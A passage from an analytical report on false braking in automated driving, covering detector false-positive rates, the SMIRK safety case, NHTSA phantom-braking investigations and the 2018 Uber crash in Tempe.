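Combining probabilities avoids the strict veto. The system multiplies three confidences (from the network, from stereo and from a simpler depth check) and weighs the result against the prior probability that a strip is an obstacle. Suppose the network gives 0.9, stereo finds nothing and counts as a neutral 0.5, and the depth check gives 0.6. The combined probability is then 93% with a prior of 50%, but 12% with a prior of 1%, and the system's threshold is 70%. Ramos and colleagues chose a prior of 50% to favour finding obstacles, although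 they estimated the true share in their dataset at less than 1%. This choice accounts for part of the high false positive rate.

The combined system had a false positive in 24.4% of the Lost and Found images, close to the 24% assumed above. At ten images a second, that would be about 8,800 images with false positives an hour, but on the road the system produced only about 50 false positives an hour at 100 km/h. Ramos and colleagues explain that Lost and Found deliberately overrepresents difficult scenes, such as unusual drawings on the road and steeply curved surfaces. If they counted a false positive that lasted several images only once, that would also explain some of the difference. Either way, the second assumption in the calculation is probably far too pessimistic for ordinary roads.

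The errors also cluster in the difficult scenes. An older stereo method in the same comparison averaged 42 false strips per image, but 40% of the images had none. The false strips came from images in which the method had estimated the shape of the road incorrectly, and a hill that causes this error in one image will cause it in the next.

The filters can be chained into a rough estimate, with factors from different systems:

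- With q at 0.9, about 340 false alarms an hour last for ten images.
- For the stereo method, Ramos and colleagues found false positives about four times rarer in the car's own corridor than elsewhere in the image. One in five would then lie in the path, which leaves 67 an hour.
- If a second sensor confirms 9% of these, as in the test of strict agreement, about six an hour remain, or one every 17 km at 100 km/h.

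Multiplying the factors assumes that each filter works equally well on the alarms that passed the previous one, which may not be true. For example, a tar patch in the middle of the lane easily passes the first two filters, though stereo should reject it because it is flat. If the images were independent, the same filters would leave one false event in about 3,200 hours.

### What share of braking would be justified

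False alarms can outnumber real obstacles even when they are rare. Pinggera and colleagues cite a 2004 report of 25,000 crashes a year in the United States due to road debris. Drivers brake or swerve for debris far more often than they crash because of it. If Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year and debris requires braking 1,000 times for every reported crash, a car would have to brake for debris about once every 190,000 km, or once every 1,900 hours at 100 km/h.

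If the car brakes for every real obstacle, these are the shares of braking events that would be justified:

| Source of the false braking rate | False events per hour | Justified share |
|---|---|---|
| Road tests by Ramos and colleagues, if every false positive caused braking | 50 | 1 in 97,000 |
| All three filters, lasting alarms | 6 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Ten alarms in a row only, independent images | 0.02 | about 3% |
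| All three filters, independent images | 0.0003 | about 60% |

The figure of 1,000 occasions per crash is a guess. If the true number were 10,000, the first three shares would be up to ten times as high, but almost all braking in the first two rows would still be false. The calculation also leaves out animals, people and stopped vehicles. A car encounters these much more often than lost cargo, but its ordinary object detectors should already handle most of them.

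Warnings in real trucks have the same problem, though it is less extreme. *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* describes a one-year US trial in which 150 trucks drove over 3 million miles with systems that warn the driver and can brake. Researchers examined a sample of 6,000 activations. According to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, 98% of the alerts about stationary objects were false for one company in the study, but very few of the alerts about following another vehicle too closely were. Overpasses, overhead signs and bends in the road were common causes of the false stationary-object alerts. These stay in place, so a truck that drives the same route every day may get the same false alert each time.

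Part of the contrast between the two kinds of alert probably arises because trucks often follow other vehicles closely but rarely encounter a stationary object in their lane. The systems may also be worse at judging stationary objects.

### SMIRK and its limit on false positives

Before a carmaker can test for false positives, it has to write down how many it will accept. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) did this in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* for SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. They published SMIRK with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Here that use is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

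Their hazard analysis rates a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but one that the driver can still prevent by braking. Braking for nothing, which they call ghost braking, can also be fatal, and they judge that the driver would have no chance to counteract it. SMIRK therefore makes several checks before it brakes:

1. The radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than 4 seconds.
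2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, an anomaly detector compares that part of the image with the training data. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and a large difference between the original and the rebuilt version marks the input as unfamiliar.
4. A set of rules rejects physically implausible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
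5. The car brakes with full force.

The anomaly detector in SMIRK can prevent braking but can't trigger it. A road anomaly detector would flag a crate in the lane so that the car could stop, whereas SMIRK's detector would reject the crate as unlike a pedestrian. This design makes sense for a system meant to brake only for pedestrians, because Borg and colleagues assume that other systems in the car handle animals and other obstacles. But it also reverses the effect of a false alarm, because the car doesn't brake if the detector wrongly flags a pedestrian as unfamiliar.

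Borg and colleagues limit false positives within 80 metres to 0.1% of images. They count per image because an object detector has no natural set of true negatives to divide by. At ten images a second, 0.1% would be 36 false positives an hour if the camera-based detector ran continuously. But it runs only when the radar reports an object on a collision course, so the number of braking events per hour also depends on how often that happens.

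These are the results on 208,884 simulated images that the developers had not used for training or tuning:

| Measure | Without anomaly detector | With anomaly detector | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% | 7% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% | 1% as written, 3% as tested |

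The system needs the anomaly detector to meet the limit on false positives. Borg and colleagues set the pedestrian network's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1% on the development images, but the rate was 0.42% on their first test set and 0.21% on this one. These rates were about two to four times the target, even though all the images came from the same simulator.

Within 80 metres, the detector removed 307 false positives and added 2,762 misses, or about nine lost detections for each false positive removed. Of those misses, 2,546 were images of a construction worker, the only man in this set. The training images included men in casual and business clothes but no construction workers, so the detector probably reacted to the work clothes. False alarms on unusual members of a known class are common, but this one prevents braking for someone who often works on the road.

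The last row of the table is a requirement about errors over time. In 99% of five-image sequences, the system must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image. With the anomaly detector, 2.3% of sequences failed. Borg and colleagues count this as a pass because they test against 3%, but the requirement as written allows only 1%.

SMIRK also uses persistence, but in an unusual way, by making rejections permanent. Under its policy of "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", an object the detector has rejected stays rejected whatever later images show. This prevents braking for a rejected cone that happens to look human in a later image. But a single wrong rejection can also cancel braking for a pedestrian altogether. To limit this risk, the detector doesn't judge objects closer than 10 metres, where it proved unreliable.

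The detector rejected all the geometric shapes that stood in for other objects. Most of the remaining false positives were distant children whom the network had outlined inaccurately, and braking for them would be correct.

In complete simulated drives, SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 basic pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid in 13 other scenarios, or in 13 more with slightly altered speeds and distances. With no ghost braking in 26 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about one such object in nine, at the usual 95% confidence level. The test also used only a few simple objects on an otherwise empty road. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator limits this kind of test because nothing appears in the scene unless a script puts it there.

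## Phantom braking in production cars and robotaxis

Phantom braking, when an automated system brakes although nothing ahead requires it, has led to thousands of complaints from drivers in the United States, several federal investigations and at least two recalls. NHTSA found no crashes from the sudden slowdowns of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y, but it linked hard braking by Cruise's self-driving cars to ten crashes. None of the investigation documents connects the braking to a road anomaly detector of the kind that researchers test on benchmarks, so the cases show what false braking does on the road but not how often such a detector would cause it.

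### The Tesla investigation

NHTSA opened its investigation on 16 February 2022, covering an estimated 416,000 cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), 354 owners had complained over nine months that their cars braked at highway speed for no reason, often several times in one drive. The complaints concerned driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front.

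The investigation ended more than four years later without a recall. NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), is dated 29 June 2026, and the agency announced the closing on 2 July. By then the number of cars covered had grown to 695,000, all from the same model years, probably in part because Tesla was still building 2022 models when the investigation began.

Sources differ on the number of complaints when the investigation opened. NHTSA's opening document gives 354, but its closing document gives 314. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) gives 300, which may be rounded from 314. NHTSA doesn't explain why its figures differ, but it may have removed duplicates or complaints about other problems.

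In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and the driver saw no vehicle ahead that could have caused it. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely.

NHTSA said it closed the case mainly because of these facts and because it had identified no collisions. It judged that the slowdowns did not shorten the distance to the car behind enough to cause a crash, and concluded that the demonstrated hazard was low. Reports had also fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the case closed. NHTSA added that closing the investigation was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

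The closing document gives no definite cause. It reports that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, and that many drivers described sunny conditions with shadows on the road. Shadows are a plausible trigger, since they can also cause false alarms in anomaly detectors. But the complaints don't prove it, because sunny days are common and a driver who sees no car ahead may blame a shadow instead.

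Oncoming traffic may have been another trigger. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla ‘phantom braking’ issue is focus of federal safety probe* cites a Washington Post analysis in which about a third of the slowdowns happened on two-lane roads or highways, for example as a truck approached from far away. According to the article, cameras can misjudge distance more easily than radar. Radar has weaknesses too, and the US truck trial found many false alerts for overpasses and overhead signs.

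Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 that were meant to reduce the slowdowns. WHYY's *Tesla faces another US investigation* reports that in October 2021 the company had recalled nearly 12,000 cars with its "Full Self-Driving" software for a similar fault and fixed them online.

The Inquirer blamed Tesla's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, the system that brakes hard just before an expected crash. In its closing document, NHTSA instead distinguished the slowdowns from emergency braking, which comes with audible and visible warnings and works whether or not cruise control is on. During the investigation, however, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) still included unnecessary emergency braking in its definition of the alleged defect. One owner quoted by WHYY described everything from a slight loss of speed to "full emergency braking".

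### Why complaints don't give a rate

Calculating a rate per kilometre requires the number of false braking events and the distance driven, and complaints provide neither. Most drivers who experience a slowdown never report it, and the share who do can change quickly.

Press coverage had a large effect on the number of Tesla complaints. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that NHTSA received 107 complaints about phantom braking in three months, or about eight a week, and then about 250 in the two weeks after a Washington Post article in early February 2022. The weekly rate rose about 15-fold, and the cars are very unlikely to have worsened that much in two weeks. In a letter to Tesla dated 4 May, NHTSA (2022) put the total for the cars under investigation at 758, more than twice the number when the investigation opened 11 weeks earlier. Tesla had released both software updates by then, although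 some of the new complaints were probably about older events.

The closing document lists 25,731 reports to Tesla, about 22 times the 1,182 complaints to NHTSA. Without duplicates, the total is 25,900 reports, and the document lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers. If these numbers cover all the reports, the reports came from about 0.5% of the cars, with an average of about seven for each of those cars.

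If each of the 695,000 cars drove 20,000 km a year for four years, they covered 56 billion km altogether. That gives one complaint to NHTSA per 47 million km, or one report of any kind per 2.1 million km. The true rate would be about one slowdown every 21,000 km if drivers reported one in 100, or one every 210 km if they reported one in 10,000. The distance driven with cruise control on is also unknown, and the rate over that distance would be higher.

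Some owners had the problem often. One Model Y driver told the Inquirer that the car had braked for nothing about eight times since June 2021, on monthly trips to Philadelphia. That is roughly once a trip, but owners whose cars do this often are the most likely to complain or talk to a newspaper, so their experience is weak evidence about the average car.

The later fall in reports is better evidence. It was large and followed software updates aimed at the problem, so it probably reflects a real improvement. But the same Model Y driver had stopped using cruise control on those trips, and a driver who does that has no more slowdowns to report. Others may have got used to the slowdowns or seen no point in complaining twice. The drop from hundreds of complaints to 19 a year doesn't mean the rate per kilometre fell by the same factor.

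NHTSA did have some more direct evidence in 148 video clips that an earlier investigation had classified as false positive slowdowns. In its 2024 letter, it asked Tesla for the speed, duration and deceleration in each. Such data can show how severe the slowdowns were, but estimating their frequency would also require knowing how many kilometres of driving the clips came from and how Tesla had selected them.

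### Honda's emergency braking

False emergency braking has a worse safety record than Tesla's slowdowns. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of Honda's collision mitigation braking system in the CR-V and Accord after 278 complaints, which included six reported crashes. By April 2024, when NHTSA advanced the case to an engineering analysis, it had 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 alleged an injury.

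NHTSA identified no crashes in the 1,182 complaints it received from Tesla owners or in the much larger number of reports to Tesla. At the rate Honda owners reported crashes, the 1,182 complaints would have included about 28. (The Inquirer mentions at least one complaint of an injury, but the closing document lists no injuries.) The most likely reason for the difference is that the Honda complaints involved emergency braking, which is harder than braking by cruise control and which drivers don't expect. Cruise control acts only when the driver has switched it on, while emergency braking can intervene at any time, including in dense city traffic.

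Including reports from Honda and other sources, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related to the braking. At least 46 of the injury incidents therefore happened without a reported crash, possibly because the sudden braking itself hurt people in the car, for instance by throwing them against their seat belts.

NHTSA has not verified each of these reports, and verifying them afterwards is hard. Honda suggested that some customers may not have understood the system's limits. Many owners said dealers could not reproduce the fault or told them it was normal. Both accounts could be true of a system that brakes wrongly only in rare situations, because a short test drive would almost never include one.

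A second investigation covers the Honda Insight and Passport from the 2019 to 2022 model years. When NHTSA moved it to an engineering analysis, the agency had 475 reports after removing duplicates. Three of the reports alleged crashes, and three involved injuries to a total of eight people.

NHTSA also asked Honda for technical figures that complaints can't supply. Its questions, included in Honda's 2024 reply, cover the system's requirements for its false positive rate and its receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of real hazards detected against the false positive rate at every threshold. With the chosen threshold, the curve would show what share of hazards Honda was willing to miss to avoid false braking. Honda submitted much of its data as confidential business information.

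### Cruise and Zoox

Robotaxi companies can record every hard stop in their fleets, so investigators don't have to rely on complaints. NHTSA began investigating Cruise, a General Motors company, in December 2022. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) reports that the investigation's data included 7,632 hard-braking events. NHTSA determined that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user (a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist).

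This is about one crash per 760 hard-braking events, but it isn't the risk of a crash from one false braking event, because the count includes every event that met thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate. If a tenth of the events were unnecessary and all ten crashes came from them, the risk would be about one in 76. The data also don't give a false braking rate, because nobody separated the justified stops from the unnecessary ones.

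Cruise recalled the software of all 1,194 vehicles in August 2024, after it had already installed updates. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) names three possible causes of the unexpected braking:

- The software wrongly predicted the path of a vehicle or cyclist close behind.
- The sensors became less precise because the other road user was so close.
- The software responded wrongly to a perceived risk ahead.

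A braking event resembles a false alarm from a road anomaly detector only when the car misjudged a risk ahead. The other events began with a real road user behind the car, so detecting fewer false obstacles would not have prevented them.

Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion. It said that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, and that it filed the recall to settle the investigation. It identified eight collisions that might be related, compared with NHTSA's ten. The recall report doesn't give Cruise's braking rate or the data on human drivers behind the comparison. The comparison also leaves out how hard the cars braked and how close the next road user was.

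NHTSA's investigation of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was similar but smaller. NHTSA opened it in May 2024 after two daylight crashes in which motorcyclists hit the back of Toyota Highlanders equipped with Zoox's driving system. Both crashes caused minor injuries. NHTSA closed the investigation in March 2025, and its *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions in part to Zoox vehicles. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries.

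Zoox recalled 258 driving systems and acknowledged that the software may have wrongly predicted a collision and braked too hard. This could happen when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk (NHTSA, 2025). In both situations the software had to predict where a familiar kind of road user would go next, not detect an unknown object, so an anomaly detector with a perfect FPR95 would not have helped.

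### When no driver can override the brakes

A Tesla driver can end a false slowdown by pressing the accelerator. In a robotaxi without a driver, the braking lasts until the software no longer registers a hazard. If the false alarm comes from something that stays in view, such as a patch of tar, the car may stop in front of it and remain there.

NHTSA also looked at Cruise vehicles that were immobilized in traffic, though not necessarily for this reason. It found that the risk depends heavily on where the vehicle stands and how visible it is, for example whether its hazard lights come on. None of the incidents it reviewed led to a crash or injury.

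Having a driver is less useful in the first second or two. According to Cruise's recall report, a human safety driver sat behind the wheel in all three of the crashes that prompted the investigation. A simple calculation shows why this may not have helped. In each of the following cases, another road user follows about one second behind and does nothing to avoid a crash:

| Braking by the car in front | Distance behind | Time until impact |
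|---|---|---|
| Slows from 70 to 55 mph in 2 seconds, then holds its speed | 31 m | 5.7 s |
| Slows from 70 to 40 mph in 3 seconds, then holds its speed | 31 m | 3.8 s |
| Brakes from 40 km/h to a stop at 8 m/s² | 10 m | 1.6 s |

The first case is in the middle of the range in the Tesla complaints. The second uses the speeds that the Model Y driver described to the Inquirer and an assumed duration. In both, the driver has time to press the accelerator and the person behind has time to brake. In the city case, a safety driver would have about a second and a half to notice the braking, decide that it is unnecessary and override it. That is close to an ordinary reaction time, so avoiding a collision depends mostly on the person behind, who may be on a motorcycle.

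How hard a car brakes therefore matters at least as much as whether a driver is present. *Vision Zero* (2019) proposes gentler automatic braking that starts earlier and limits how abruptly the deceleration can change. It argues that false positives would then be much less dangerous, so the system could use a lower threshold and miss fewer real hazards. Tesla's record of many slowdowns and no identified collisions fits this argument, but the milder false braking still frightened drivers and led some to stop using the system.

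### Measuring false activations on the road

Calculating a false activation rate requires recording both activations and distance driven, then deciding which activations were false. The US truck trial did much of this. NHTSA reports that none of the trucks had a rear-end crash of the kind the systems are designed to prevent. False emergency braking occurred, but according to Transport Topics' *Collision Avoidance Systems Succeed in NHTSA Field Test*, it was much shorter on average than other emergency braking. Short braking gives a following driver less to react to, which may be one reason false activations don't always lead to crashes.

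Researchers examined only a sample of the activations, so the trial measured the share of each kind of alert that was false. Multiplying that share by the number of alerts of that kind per mile gives the false alerts per mile. Even the very high share of false stationary-object alerts at one company could mean anything from a rare nuisance to several false alerts a day, depending on how often those alerts occurred. Most of these false alerts were warnings rather than braking.

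It can be difficult to tell whether an activation was false. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) describes this as a fundamental problem of field tests, for which engineers often rely on their own judgment. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary, or it may have prevented a crash.

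In shadow mode, the system decides when it would brake but doesn't touch the brakes, so engineers can see what happens without the intervention. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) used shadow mode for the first 10 million km of driving with a learned emergency braking system. Experts reviewed every decision to brake, and a second check confirmed whether it was valid or false.

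For this stage, the study measures the ratio of valid to false activations, which is not a rate per kilometre either. With 100 valid and 10 false activations in 10 million km, the ratio is 10. In calmer traffic with only 20 valid activations over the same distance, 10 false ones would give a ratio of 2, although the system would be no more likely to brake for nothing. The distance is known, so a count of the false activations would be enough to calculate the rate.

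Even 10 million km without a false activation would only establish, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the system's true rate is no higher than one in 3.3 million km. Shadow mode also can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the braking.

The acceptable rate of false braking depends on the benchmark. In one example, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) requires unintended emergency braking to be no more likely than a rear-end collision caused by a human driver. This is a strict standard, because most false braking does not end in a collision.

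If human drivers caused one rear-end collision every 2 million km, a carmaker would need 6 million km without any false braking, or 10 million km with at most one event, to show with 95% confidence that false braking is rarer than those collisions. Ramos and colleagues measured one false positive every 2 km with their stereo-camera system, which is a million times that collision rate. Many of those false positives would not have caused braking, but the difference gives an idea of how much the rest of the system would have to filter out.

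### What scripted tests can show

Regulators test for false braking in a few staged situations. The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, had two such tests when NHTSA issued it in 2024. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those that cover holes at roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked cars at the same speed. In both tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of deceleration to what the driver's own braking produces.

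UN Regulation 152, which applies to cars and light vans in Europe and many other countries, relies more on an assessment of the design. The carmaker must show that the system avoids emergency braking when no collision is imminent, and the assessment includes a set of specified traffic situations. Neither rule limits the number of false activations per kilometre.

Such tests are good at finding errors that happen every time, but they can miss rare ones. If the radar mistakes every steel plate for a stopped car, one pass is enough to show it. Ten clean passes in a row are compatible with false braking at one plate in four, and 100 clean passes with one in 34. At that rate, a million cars each crossing one plate a month would produce about 29,000 false activations every month.

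More passes over the same plate would help with this, but would not reveal triggers that nobody has thought of. *Improving AEBS Validation* therefore describes road tests as indispensable, since neither simulations nor test tracks fully reproduce real traffic. Neither of the American tests includes the circumstances in the Tesla complaints, such as shadows on a sunny highway or a distant oncoming truck.

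Carmakers say the US standard will cause more false braking. The rule requires automatic emergency braking in all new cars by September 2029, with tests at higher speeds than before. *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (Automotive News, 2024) quotes a petition in which an industry alliance predicts more rear-end collisions from drivers who don't expect the car ahead to brake.

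The prediction is plausible, because a faster car must start braking farther from an obstacle, when the sensors have less evidence. *Vision Zero* noted in 2019 that emergency braking worked only at low speeds because false positives are more dangerous at high speeds. But the carmakers would benefit from a less demanding standard, and a better sensor can reduce both misses and false alarms. Judging the rule would require comparing the collisions it prevents with those it causes, and two scripted tests provide almost no evidence about the latter.

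The standard also covers only emergency braking. A typical Tesla slowdown, 15 mph in two seconds, is about 0.34 g, which would exceed the American limit if the emergency system had caused it. But NHTSA attributed the slowdown to cruise control and related functions, so a car could pass both tests and still brake for shadows.

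## Braking withheld to avoid false alarms: the Uber crash of 2018

Engineers can reduce phantom braking by making a car wait before it brakes, but then it may brake too late for a real obstacle. On 18 March 2018, a test car with such a delay struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, although its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. Uber had programmed the driving system to hold back emergency braking for one second in case the hazard was a false alarm. The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay used up most of the remaining time. But the delay probably wasn't the only reason she died. For more than four seconds the system had failed to predict that she would cross the car's path, and Uber had programmed it not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable.

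### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 45 mph at night on a lit road. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

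The last column below gives the steady deceleration that would have stopped the car before it reached the woman, calculated from NTSB's speeds and distances:

| Seconds before impact | Label and predicted path | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | "Other" (unknown object), stationary | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, driving along the next lane | 2.7 |
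| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and "other" | 2.8 to 3.9 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, riding along the next lane | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | "Other", stationary, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; the one-second delay begins | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | Same; the delay ends and an alert sounds | too late to stop |

About 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the object, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked only after the impact.

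Whenever the system changed the label, it discarded the woman's earlier positions and treated her as a new object. If the label then stayed the same, the system predicted that she would continue along her lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It also treated every object labeled "other" as stationary and ignored any that were not directly in the car's path.

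A road anomaly detector might therefore have added little. The system already had a label for unknown objects and applied it to the woman several times, but the car didn't drive more cautiously as a result.

### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which the deceleration changes. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes what the system did next:

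1. For one second it suppressed braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this time, but no alert told her to.
2. If the hazard remained and braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

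Uber told NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

Removing only the delay would probably have changed little in Tempe. The system had already determined that it couldn't avoid the collision within its limits, so the third rule would have applied at once. The car would have slowed gently and sounded the alert a second earlier, leaving the operator just over a second to react.

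Hard braking would have helped more, but the jerk limit restricted it. At 5 m/s³, a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s² of deceleration from no braking, but only 1.2 seconds were available. The car was already slowing slightly for a planned turn. If it had also begun emergency braking with 1.2 seconds left, within both limits, it would have hit the woman at roughly 31 mph instead of 39. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been about 22 mph. The delay, the ban on braking to soften a crash and the jerk limit all made the car's braking less abrupt, and together they removed most of the benefit of recognising the emergency.

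### The Volvo brakes and the operator

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Connecticut Public (2018) quoted Uber's early explanation that emergency braking was disabled under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". In the final investigation, Uber and Volvo gave technical reasons for switching off the Volvo system: the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. The one-second delay is therefore stronger evidence than the disabled Volvo system that Uber withheld braking because of concern about false alarms.

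Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the real car was travelling at about the top speed for Volvo's pedestrian function, 43 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course at the correct speed, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

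With the Volvo system off, the operator was the main protection in an emergency. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start responding. This operator had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards her phone, and she looked up only about a second before impact. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, and its supervisors rarely checked the videos from inside the cars.

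The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation less well when it seldom fails. A human driver is therefore a poor safeguard against rare failures to brake.

### The causes that NTSB named

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and insufficient protection against operator complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

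NTSB considered that Uber's one-second delay in braking might be technically reasonable in a system still under development, since such systems are expected to make errors. It criticized Uber for combining the delay with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. NTSB found that withholding hard braking in those cases made testing on public roads more dangerous, as did switching off the Volvo system without fully replacing its functions.

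### How false alarms can lead to missed obstacles

The crash can be used to test a more general argument about detectors that raise many false alarms:

1. False alarms lead engineers to delay braking or to filter detections.
2. Delays and filters cost time or discard some real obstacles.
3. A vehicle therefore brakes in time for a smaller share of obstacles than its detector finds on a benchmark.

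Uber's explanation supports the claim that false alarms lead engineers to delay braking. But the NTSB gives no false alarm rate for the system, so it isn't clear how much unnecessary braking the delay prevented. Uber had reason to worry about sudden stops, because other vehicles had hit the rear of its test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded in the 18 months before Tempe. The NTSB doesn't report how many of these followed hard braking.

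During the one-second delay, the car travelled about 19 of the 22 metres that remained when the system recognised the emergency. Requiring several detections in a row also makes the car travel further before it brakes. Whether the lost time changes the outcome depends on what the car is allowed to do with it, and in this case the other braking rules would have kept the car from using most of that second anyway.

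Tempe also shows that a car can detect an obstacle and still fail to brake for it. The system tracked the woman until impact, so a test of detection alone would have counted her as found. A simple formula describes the difference:

effective recall = share of obstacles detected × share of those that pass the filters × share of those for which the car responds in time

If the three shares are 95%, 90% and 90%, the car responds in time to 77% of obstacles. A detector with lower benchmark recall can therefore work better in practice. Suppose one detector finds 95% of obstacles but needs a strict filter that keeps 80% of them, while another finds 90% and needs a mild filter that keeps 95%. Without counting obstacles missed because of delayed braking, the first has an effective recall of 76% and the second 86%. Real filters discard some obstacles, as the one added to maximized entropy did on Lost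 and Found.

The Tempe crash is weaker evidence that false alarms caused the loss of effective recall. The system lost most of the available time by predicting the wrong path, and the NTSB attributes that error to missing functions, not to a filter against false alarms. One crash also can't show how often suppression makes a car miss an obstacle.

### Better sensors and gentler braking

Engineers can make the trade-off less severe by improving the sensors or the interpretation of their data. *Designing and Assessing Vehicle Safety Functions with a Use Case Approach* names lighting and speed as common limits on automatic braking for pedestrians, and argues that better or additional sensors can let it work in more conditions. In the Uber crash, better interpretation of the sensor data would have helped more than another sensor. The car already had a lidar with a range of over 100 metres, eight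 radars and eleven cameras, and they detected the woman early enough.

Gentle braking works best if it starts before the danger is certain. Braking at 3 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car only to about 35 mph by the time it reached the woman's position. Braking from 2.6 seconds would have slowed it to about 22 mph and given her an extra 0.7 seconds to walk clear. But at 2.6 seconds the system did not yet predict a collision. To brake then, it would have had to slow for an object beside the car's path whose label kept changing, and slowing for every such object could cause a great deal of unnecessary braking.

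Uber made several changes before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018:

- The system no longer delayed emergency braking, and it could brake hard to soften a crash that it couldn't prevent.
- It kept an object's tracking history when the label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.
- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on, after Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and the two companies arranged which system would have priority.
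- Each car carried two people, and a camera system warned the person driving after several seconds of looking away.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version of the software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Braking at about 2.6 m/s² would have been enough to stop from there, so the system wouldn't have needed an emergency manoeuvre.

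Uber also reported no increase in hard braking for false hazards after it removed the delay, but by then its cars were driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Braking at 7 m/s², a car stops in about 9 metres from 25 mph, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph. A slower car can get closer to a possible hazard, and so get clearer evidence, before it has to brake. The result therefore doesn't show that Uber could have removed the delay at 45 mph without more false braking.

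### Missed and false braking in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is the international standard for hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. ISO first published it as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), and a full standard followed in 2022. The Tempe crash fits this description because the system reported no faults and followed its braking rules as designed. But the standard wouldn't have applied directly, because it came later and covers production vehicles.

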